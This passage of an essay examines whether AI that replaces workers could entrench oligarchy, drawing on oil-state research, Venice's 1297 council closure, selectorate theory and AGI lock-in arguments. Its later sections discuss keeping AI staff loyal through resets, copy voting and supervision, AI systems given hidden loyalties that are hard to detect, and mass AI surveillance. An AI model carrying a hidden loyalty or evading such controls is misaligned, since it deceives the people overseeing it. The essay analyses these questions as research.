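*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies still needed many human workers, those workers would keep much of their leverage. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong makes nearly the opposite objection, that Drago and Laine seem to assume progress will stop after AI can do every job but before it becomes dangerous. An AI oligarchy would need AI that is good enough to replace most workers and that its owners can still control.

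### Why elites share power

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that nineteenth-century elites feared revolution and so gave the vote to people who would then tax them. Britain widened the franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a rich minority rules a poor majority that can rebel only in some years, when it is well organised. The rich can pay the poor not to revolt in a dangerous year, but the poor know that the payments will stop when the danger passes. The poor accept the payments if dangerous years are common, because the payments then come often. If such years are rare, they will settle only for the vote, which lets them set taxes in the quiet years as well. A constantly threatening labour movement may therefore win welfare payments instead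 of democracy. They suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state.

In the model, the rich cannot use repression, but Acemoglu and Robinson's *Democratization or Repression* adds that option. In that paper, small concessions look like weakness and encourage larger demands, so an elite may have to choose between repression and full democracy. It will concede when repression would leave it worse off than sharing its wealth.

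An invented example shows how AI could change that choice. A government collects 100 a year in revenue. Workers demand services that would cost 20 a year, and will strike for half of any year in which the government refuses. If a strike stops 70% of revenue while it lasts, refusing costs the government 35 in lost revenue and 5 in extra policing. Agreeing is cheaper, and would be for any demand below 40. If AI companies supply most of the revenue and a strike stops only 10% of it, refusing costs 10, including the policing, so the government saves money by refusing. With the demand still at 20, refusing is cheaper whenever a strike would stop less than 30% of revenue.

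| | Before AI | After AI | After AI, with three times the revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Share a general strike could stop | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Revenue lost in a six-month strike | 35 | 5 | 15 |
| Extra policing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Most the workers could win in a year | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| The same, as a share of revenue | 40% | 10% | 7% |

AI surveillance would weaken the workers further. If it cut the cost of policing from 5 to 1, the most they could win in the middle column would fall from 10 to 6. Growth would partly offset this. If revenue grew to 300, meeting the original demand of 20 would cost the government no more than refusing it. The government might therefore keep its people comfortable, as some oil monarchies do, but they would have no way to get a larger share.

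The example leaves out elections. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that elites cannot take the vote back once they have given it. People in today's democracies already have the vote, so losing the power to strike would harm them most if it also let governments cancel, rig or ignore elections. Whether governments could do this depends partly on what sustains democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within elites and pressure from the middle class also helped to extend the vote, especially to women. If those forces also sustain democracy today, democracy depends less on workers' ability to strike.

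### Does oil hinder democracy?

Ross tested the idea on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its reliance on oil by its fuel exports as a share of GDP. He accounted for income, religion, OECD membership and the country's democracy score five years earlier. A country that relied on oil exports as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost 1.5 points. Metal and ore exports had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not, which fits the rentier theory.

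Ross found less support for his explanations of the effect. Accounting for taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%, and accounting for military spending reduced it by 6%, so neither explains most of it. The effect also stopped being statistically significant when he used country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time to remove lasting differences in culture and history.

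Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, also compared each country with itself over time, using records that go back as far as 1800. They found no general tendency for oil or minerals to make countries less democratic. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, only eight showed the predicted pattern, 19 showed the opposite, and 26 showed no clear pattern.

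In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and argued that such a long period hides a recent change. Before the 1970s, a few international companies kept most of the rents from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries producing at least $100 of oil per person became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries, but after 1980 the other countries did so at more than twice the oil producers' rate.

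Andersen and Ross also object that comparing oil states with their own past cannot show how oil affected them. Many became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil did so much faster. Still, they find a modest effect, estimating that oil explains about 4.5% of the variation in democracy scores within authoritarian oil producers after 1984, and acknowledge that they cannot prove nationalisation caused the change.

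Other researchers still disagree. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil on any of three measures of democracy and freedom. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, write that oil revenue arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and that Indonesia and Mexico became democracies despite being major oil producers.

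Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, considers the evidence robust that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. But Andersen and Ross cite studies that find no average effect on countries that are already democracies. The best-supported claim is therefore narrower than the one writers on AI often make. If AI income worked the same way, it would probably help the Chinese Communist Party stay in power, but would not by itself end democracy in the United States.

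### Norway and Oman

Norway and Oman both became rich from oil, but Norwegians controlled their government before the oil money arrived. Norway had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with capable officials, working courts and a critical press. It put its oil revenue into a public fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person.

Oman was desperately poor when Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970. Under his rule, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Omanis became much healthier, but Qaboos decided how to spend the oil money, and they could not vote him out.

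In Equatorial Guinea, rents per person were similar to Oman's, but the president's circle kept most of the money. Child deaths there fell only from 263 to 109 per thousand births. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, argue that Gulf monarchs built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson model a similar mechanism. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could detect opposition early and use drones against an uprising.

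Norway's success doesn't prove that good institutions are enough. The LessWrong commenter objects that Norway and Congo, another of Drago and Laine's examples, differ in too many other ways. Norway also relies less on oil than Oman does. In 1995, fuel exports were worth 13% of Norway's GDP and 38% of Oman's.

The effect of oil also depends on income. In Ross's model, an oil field producing $10 billion a year for export lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if average income is $800, but by only 0.16 if it is $8,000. Better evidence that institutions matter comes from Masi and Ricciuti, whom Drago and Laine also cite. They found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already relatively democratic did not.

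The United States is much more like Norway than Oman in its wealth and institutions, but AI that replaced most workers would test those institutions harder than oil tested Norway's. Norwegian voters had to control only one new source of income, and the country still needed their work for almost everything else.

### How AI income differs from oil income

AI fits only part of Beblawi's definition of a rentier state. Few people produce AI, but companies rather than governments sell it, and many of the American companies' customers are in the United States rather than abroad. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil began to protect authoritarian governments only after those governments took the rents from oil companies. As long as AI companies keep most of their income, the rulers of an AI-rich country may not become as independent of their citizens as the rulers of oil states.

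Governments that do not need their citizens' work might depend on AI companies instead. If these companies supplied most of the taxes, their owners could threaten the government with a far greater loss than strikers could. Norway can tax its oil fields heavily because they cannot move, but an AI company can build its next data centre elsewhere. Oil income has tended to strengthen autocrats, whereas AI income could strengthen company owners and bring a country closer to oligarchy. If the government nationalised the companies, it would be more like an oil state.

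Competition could leave AI companies with little rent for anyone to tax. Prices for language models have already fallen steeply. Cheaper AI benefits consumers and other businesses, which makes it harder for a few laboratories to dominate the economy, but it would not restore workers' leverage. If businesses used cheap AI to replace staff, much of the gain could go to the businesses' owners, or to whoever owned the land, electricity supply and chips that AI requires.

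Oil states can also sell to foreigners who earn their money in other ways, but if AI replaced workers everywhere, companies would have fewer customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, so most businesses would suffer if people lost their incomes. Drago and Laine reply that governments, companies and the very rich could trade land, energy and robots among themselves, and spend their wealth on armies or colonising Mars.

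An economy like that is possible, but it would be very different from the present one, and many business owners would lose money during the transition. They would therefore have a reason to support payments that let people keep buying. But each company would prefer the others to pay, so companies' need for customers protects people less than their need for workers does.

### Labour's share of income

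Labour's share is the part of a country's income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. Kulveit and colleagues cite data showing that the American share has stayed around 60% for more than a century, despite huge changes in technology. Other recent estimates are closer to 55%, and the figure varies with how statisticians treat the self-employed. Because the measures differ this much, a decline of a few points would be hard to attribute to AI. By either estimate, workers still receive more than half of national income, which is far from the world Drago and Laine describe.

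Labour's share could also be a misleading measure of people's welfare. If the economy tripled in size while labour's share fell from 60% to 30%, total pay would rise by half. Most people might feel richer, even though capital owners' share of income had risen from 40% to 70%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and warn that prosperity could hide it. The share of tax revenue that comes from ordinary people's work would measure more directly how much a government needs them.

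### Sharing the income in time

A citizen dividend pays everyone an equal share of the income from a common asset. Alaska has paid its residents one from its oil fund since 1982, but the governor cut the payment by about half in 2016. Whoever controls the money can stop paying, which is the same weakness Acemoglu and Robinson find in temporary payments to the poor. Drago and Laine add that a country paying its people a basic income from AI taxes might fall behind rivals that did not.

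Government stakes in AI companies could help fund a dividend, but they would raise little now. A tenth of a company worth $1 trillion is worth about $300 per American, and the yearly income from it would be far less. Stakes would matter more if AI came to dominate the economy. If AI companies made profits equal to 30% of today's $32 trillion GDP, a tenth of those profits would pay each American about $2,800 a year, which would be a useful supplement but not enough to live on.

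The history of oil also gives reason for caution about public ownership. Oil appears to have become an obstacle to democracy after governments took control of it, because the money then went to rulers who did not have to answer for it. Public stakes are much safer where voters can already remove the government. Even there, the legislature should control the income so that a president cannot use it to reward supporters.

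Giving people their own shares would make the income harder to take away, because the government would have to confiscate property from almost everyone. But poor households might soon sell their shares to rich ones unless the law limited sales. Ordinary shares would also give people little control over companies like Meta, whose founder holds a majority of the votes.

Drago and Laine want to prevent AI disasters, spread AI tools that keep people economically useful, and make institutions more democratic. They write in *The Intelligence Curse* that institutional reforms alone would not be stable, so they emphasize keeping people useful. However, it is hard to think of a tool that could keep most people's work valuable if AI could do all of it better and more cheaply. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment.

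People would get better terms by bargaining early, whatever form the sharing takes. In the invented example, workers could win up to 40 a year while a strike could stop 70% of revenue, but only 10 once it could stop 10%. They would do best to bargain early for something lasting, such as shares or a constitutional right to a dividend. But few people will strike over a loss that has not happened yet, and owners who expect AI to replace their workers have a strong incentive to delay a deal.

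## Venice after 1297 and what brings oligarchies to an end

Workers might secure a lasting share of AI income by bargaining early, but a ruling group can also act early to protect itself. The richest merchants of Venice did so after 1297, when newcomers were overtaking them. The hereditary nobility they created governed until the republic fell in 1797.

### How Venice opened and closed

Puga and Trefler (2014), in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, argue that foreign trade first spread power in Venice and then concentrated it. Until 1032, most doges, the city's elected rulers, came from three dynasties. After Christian fleets regained the eastern Mediterranean in the 960s, trade with Constantinople enriched many other families. In 1032 a silk merchant became doge, and doges could no longer appoint their successors. In 1172, after a crowd killed a doge whose fleet had come home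 in disarray, the leading merchants created a parliament, the Great Council, which took over much of the doge's power.

A contract called the colleganza helped poorer men join the trade. An investor who stayed in Venice supplied money or goods, and a travelling merchant took them abroad. The investor usually received three-quarters of any profit and bore any loss. In one surviving contract, Giovanni Agadi entrusted 300 pounds of Venetian pennies to Zaccaria Stagnario for a voyage to Constantinople. A well-timed voyage could double the money, and Stagnario would then keep 75 pounds without having risked any of his own.

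New wealth brought political power. Puga and Trefler compiled the names of 8,178 council members from 1261 to 1296. Of the 162 families with seats in the early 1260s, 47 had none by the mid-1290s. The Caroso family rose from no seats to 28th place, while the Faliers, who had given Venice two doges, fell from 6th to 17th.

The established families failed four times between 1286 and 1296 to gain permanent control of the council, before succeeding on 28 February 1297. Under the new rule, a man who had sat in the previous four years kept his seat if he had the approval of 12 of the 40 members of a smaller council, which the old families controlled. It was much harder for outsiders to join. By 1323 a man could join only if his father and grandfather had been members. Historians call these changes the Serrata, or closure. The share of families losing their last seat each year fell from about 1.2%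 before the closure to 0.14% afterwards.

The nobles won over many potential opponents by admitting them to the council, which grew from about 415 members to about 950. Of the 257 families on the council in 1323, 107 had held no seats just before the closure. But some of those left out turned to violence. In 1300 a commoner named Boccono led 11 associates into the council chamber, apparently to kill some members and frighten the rest into reversing the closure. Someone had overheard the plot, and the authorities executed all 12 that night. An armed uprising in 1310 failed after a defector revealed it and a storm kept two groups of rebels from coordinating. The nobles then set up the Council of Ten to hunt down the rebels' supporters, and it soon had its own police.

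The nobles also restricted trade. Galleys, fast ships with large crews, carried the most profitable cargoes, such as silk and spices. In the 1320s the state took over the galley convoys and auctioned the use of each ship to nobles only. A law of 1324 barred merchants from shipping goods worth more than their assessed wealth, which excluded the men the colleganza had helped most. Officials enforced the law only in some years.

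Commoners took part in 51% of the surviving colleganza contracts from 1241–1261, 27% of those from 1310–1323, and only one of the 34 from 1324–1342. These figures overstate how suddenly commoners disappeared, because all 34 later contracts come from a single notary who had fewer commoners among his clients. Commoners took part in 7 of his 44 contracts from 1317–1323, so the share in his records fell from 16% to 3%, based on only eight contracts involving commoners.

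### Did the closure ruin Venice?

Over the next two centuries, a few noble families increasingly excluded the others from the galley trade. Between 1495 and 1529, 30 people from 17 families owned 38% of all galley shares. A galley's cargo could be worth more than 150,000 ducats, so families raised the money through marriage alliances. Puga and Trefler traced 6,959 noble marriages between 1400 and 1599 and found that the best-connected 10% of families in the 1400s all came from the 25% of families that had held the most council seats before the closure. In 1506 one merchant told his son to collude with other galley operators to buy wool cheaply in Valencia, and the operators colluded again to sell it at a high price in Venice.

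Many nobles, perhaps most, were poor by the late fourteenth century. They could still vote, and in 1367 they won a law requiring the Great Council's approval for every candidate for a government job. The richest families opposed it, and it passed only on the fifth attempt. Later laws reserved some jobs for poor nobles. The weaker members of even a closed oligarchy could bargain as long as their votes counted.

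Puga and Trefler see the closure as the beginning of the end of Venice's maritime economy. By the mid-1500s, industries such as wool, glass and printing had overtaken shipping, and one historian they cite says the galley monopoly drove nobles away from the sea. But the shift from shipping to industry did not necessarily make Venice poorer. Plague and wars with Genoa harmed trade after the closure, but it recovered after 1380, and in the early 1400s the city conquered a large territory on the mainland. Venice later faced Ottoman expansion and a Portuguese sea route to India.

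Nobody has the income records needed to separate these causes. The only systematic record of wealth from the period is a tax register of 1379. Historians also disagree about whether the closure was a sharp break, and whether the rebels of 1310 were fighting it or pursuing personal and family feuds. The evidence that the closure kept the same families in power is much stronger than the evidence that it impoverished the city.

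### Why a few people end up in charge

The Venetian nobles closed their council on purpose, but the German-born sociologist Robert Michels argued that small groups take control even of organisations committed to equality. In *Political Parties* (1911), he studied Europe's socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats, to which he had belonged. A party with hundreds of thousands of members cannot hold a meeting about every decision, so it employs officials. They learn how to run the party, and they control its newspapers and money. Most members lack the time or knowledge to challenge them. Eventually the officials care more about preserving the party and their own positions than about its original aims. Michels called this tendency the "iron law of oligarchy".

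The law has exceptions, such as the American printers' union described in *Union Democracy* (Lipset, Trow and Coleman, 1956), where two organised parties regularly voted each other out of office. AI could weaken the tendency towards oligarchy by giving ordinary members expert help with budgets and rules, or strengthen it if the leaders chose which AI system the members used.

In the selectorate theory of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, the selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. A leader who needs few supporters can reward them with private favours, while one who needs millions has to offer benefits that everyone shares.

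Suppose a ruler has 100 to give away and needs ten supporters. A rival would give away the same amount but pick ten supporters at random from the selectorate. If the selectorate has 20 people, a supporter who defects has a one-in-two chance of getting 10, which is worth 5 on average. The ruler can keep all ten supporters loyal by paying them slightly more than 5 each, or about 50 in total. If the selectorate has 1,000 people, each supporter is easier to replace, so the chance falls to one in a hundred and the ruler can keep all ten loyal for about 1 in total.

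By this reasoning, the Venetian closure also protected nobles from the doge, because he could not replace them with commoners. AI that could do a supporter's work would have the opposite effect, since a ruler could replace any supporter with a copy of the AI. In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) object that selectorate theory cannot explain how one kind of regime becomes another, because it treats the sizes of the two groups as fixed. They give more weight to which interests the ruling group represents and whether its members can restrain the leader.

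### How authoritarian regimes end

Geddes and colleagues identify 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime by the rules that decide which group leaders come from and who influences them, so a regime can outlast several rulers. When assassins killed President Anwar Sadat of Egypt, another officer from his inner circle took over and the regime continued. The data contain 4,587 yearly observations, about 16 per regime. The average regime lasted longer than 16 years, because some began before 1946 and others were still in power in 2010.

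Only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime. More than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. Democracy was less likely if one person had held wide discretion in the old regime or if the regime ended in violence. Democracy has become a more common outcome since the Cold War, but the fall of an oligarchy often only changes who rules, as Michels would have expected.

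*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* describes a broader data set, covering more than 2,000 regimes from 1789 to 2016. These regimes most often ended in coups or in changes that the people in power directed themselves. Most rulers therefore have at least as much reason to worry about their own colleagues as about a popular uprising.

### What advanced AI would change

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) examines why past governments failed to last and whether those causes would still operate once AI could do every task as well and as cheaply as people.

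Outside rivals would probably remain the most reliable check on an oligarchy. Napoleon's army ended the Venetian republic, and foreign armies ended Nazi Germany after 12 years. A rival can also force change without invading. Japan had almost given up guns when an American fleet arrived in 1853 and frightened its government into rearming. AI would make a country safer from its rivals only if the country had a large lead in AI. The American atomic monopoly lasted four years, and Chinese AI laboratories are now only months behind American ones. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a world government would have no outside rivals, but somebody would first have to create that government.

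Succession can change a regime's policies, but it matters less than it might seem. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god but one, and the old religion returned after he died. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite an estimate by Anders Sandberg that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most dictators lose power in other ways first. AI officials that never died or changed their aims could do more than anti-ageing medicine to preserve a regime, because they would continue a ruler's policies after his death.

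AI could prevent some splits among the powerful but not others. A ruler with machines that obeyed him would no longer need to fear that his generals would refuse an order, but the owners of those machines could still quarrel. In Venice, the Tron and Venier families were powerful before the closure but later lost their place in the galley trade, and in the 1500s they fiercely opposed the families that controlled it. Rich donors from the AI industry were already backing opposing sides in the 2026 American elections.

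Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals who distrusted one another could design AI to enforce a compromise and give it the military power to do so. That might end some disputes for good. But each rival would have to believe that nobody had given the AI a hidden loyalty, and experiments so far suggest that such loyalties are hard to detect.

Revolts would become much harder. The Venetian nobles survived 1300 and 1310 partly by luck, and a government with enough AI informers would depend less on luck. Finnveden and colleagues put the cost of renting about as much computing power as a human brain at $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, using one brain's worth of computing power to watch each of eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times the world's output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be about 6% of output. The price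 of computing has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold each decade, so complete surveillance could become affordable within a generation. Governments could afford much sooner to watch only the people they considered dangerous.

Stagnation rarely ends a regime by itself. It leaves the country weaker than its rivals or its people angrier, and that weakness or anger then brings the government down. A closed elite usually stagnates because it excludes talented outsiders, but AI might supply the talent and keep the economy growing. A regime without rivals could also survive stagnation.

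### Could one group's rule become permanent?

Finnveden and colleagues think advanced AI would make it possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, though they do not claim that anyone will build one. The institution would begin with unchallenged military and economic power, perhaps because most of the world's powers had agreed to set it up.

First, an institution would need to preserve its goals. Written laws leave gaps that later generations fill in their own way. An institution could instead store an entire AI mind, or eventually a digital copy of a human one, and ask it how the founders would have judged a new case. It could keep copies in many places and compare them to correct errors. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 0.03%. With five copies, the chance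 that most are wrong falls to about 0.001%.

The institution would also need AI staff that kept to those goals. Stored data can stay the same forever, but an AI system that works in the world has to learn, and learning might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues propose frequently resetting systems to a version that has passed tests. Fresh copies could supervise experienced ones, and many copies with different experiences could vote on difficult decisions. If an argument reliably changed the systems' goals, the institution could keep them from encountering it. At the extreme, it could stop philosophical and technological progress altogether.

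Voting protects only against mistakes that copies of a model make independently, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Finnveden and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out every source of drift, and are less sure of this step than of the claims about storing goals and defeating opponents. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could last trillions of years, unless it met an alien civilisation.

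The argument also assumes that developers can make AI reliably pursue the goals they choose. Finnveden and colleagues expect this to be possible with enough time and money, partly because a dominant institution could use slow and costly methods without fear of competitors. But a group still racing to become dominant would have to trust its AI before it had enough power to test the AI properly.

Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, described his own case for lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in most important century lock-in*. At the time, its technical support was informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* grew partly out of Riedel's unfinished work and is much more thorough, but it is still an argument about technology that nobody has built. However, an oligarchy could do great harm in far less than a million years, and the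 Venetian nobility lasted about five centuries with paper records and human informers.

### Does cheap AI spread power?

The opposing view is that no group could keep powerful AI to itself for long enough. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have stayed close to the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several measures of the gap:

| What Epoch AI compared | Published | How far open models trailed |
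|---|---|---|
| General capabilities | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General capabilities | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

In August 2025 Epoch AI also found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year. The OECD's figures imply that the price of a given level of quality roughly halved each year between early 2024 and early 2026.

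The true gap may be wider than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis, a measured gap of four months would be nearly eight. But some people run open models through outside hosting companies that may degrade them, which would make the gap on private tests look too large.

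*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can already do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. A small group with such a model could threaten a government that had failed to fix the security flaws in its computers. Journalists and opposition parties could use the same models to study budgets or check official claims.

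For tasks like these, a model only has to be good enough, and it does not become less useful when someone else gets a better one. In a contest, the difference between the two sides matters more. In chess, for example, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% of the available points. If both gain 500 points over the next year, the weaker player will be better than the stronger one used to be, but will still lose as often. Cyberattack and defence, financial trading and military planning resemble chess in this respect.

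The gap behind the best model can therefore stay large even as last year's best model becomes almost free. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that in June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model scored 60. Citizens using GLM-5.2 against a group with the better model would have gained little from having a model as good as the one that group's suppliers had offered in the spring.

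People who can download a model's weights for free also need computers to run it. If the price of running a model halves, everyone can run twice as many copies for the same money, but a group with a hundred times as much computing power as another can still run a hundred times as many. Venetian commoners were in a similar position after 1324. They knew how to write a colleganza and where to buy spices, but they could not bid for the galleys.

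The supply of open models could also stop. Lambert (2026) observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that all the open models that attracted wide attention over the previous year came from China, while earlier ones had almost always come from Meta. A few Chinese companies could end most of this diffusion by keeping their next models closed, and either government could order companies to do so.

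Those with a temporary lead can make it last by using it to change the rules. Venice's old families were losing seats every year when they closed the council, and they would probably have lost control if they had waited another generation. An AI company or government that expected its rivals to catch up in six months would have a similar reason to act before then. It could seek exclusive military contracts, control over the supply of chips or a law against open-weight models. Rivals who later built equally good AI would also need enough political power to undo those measures.
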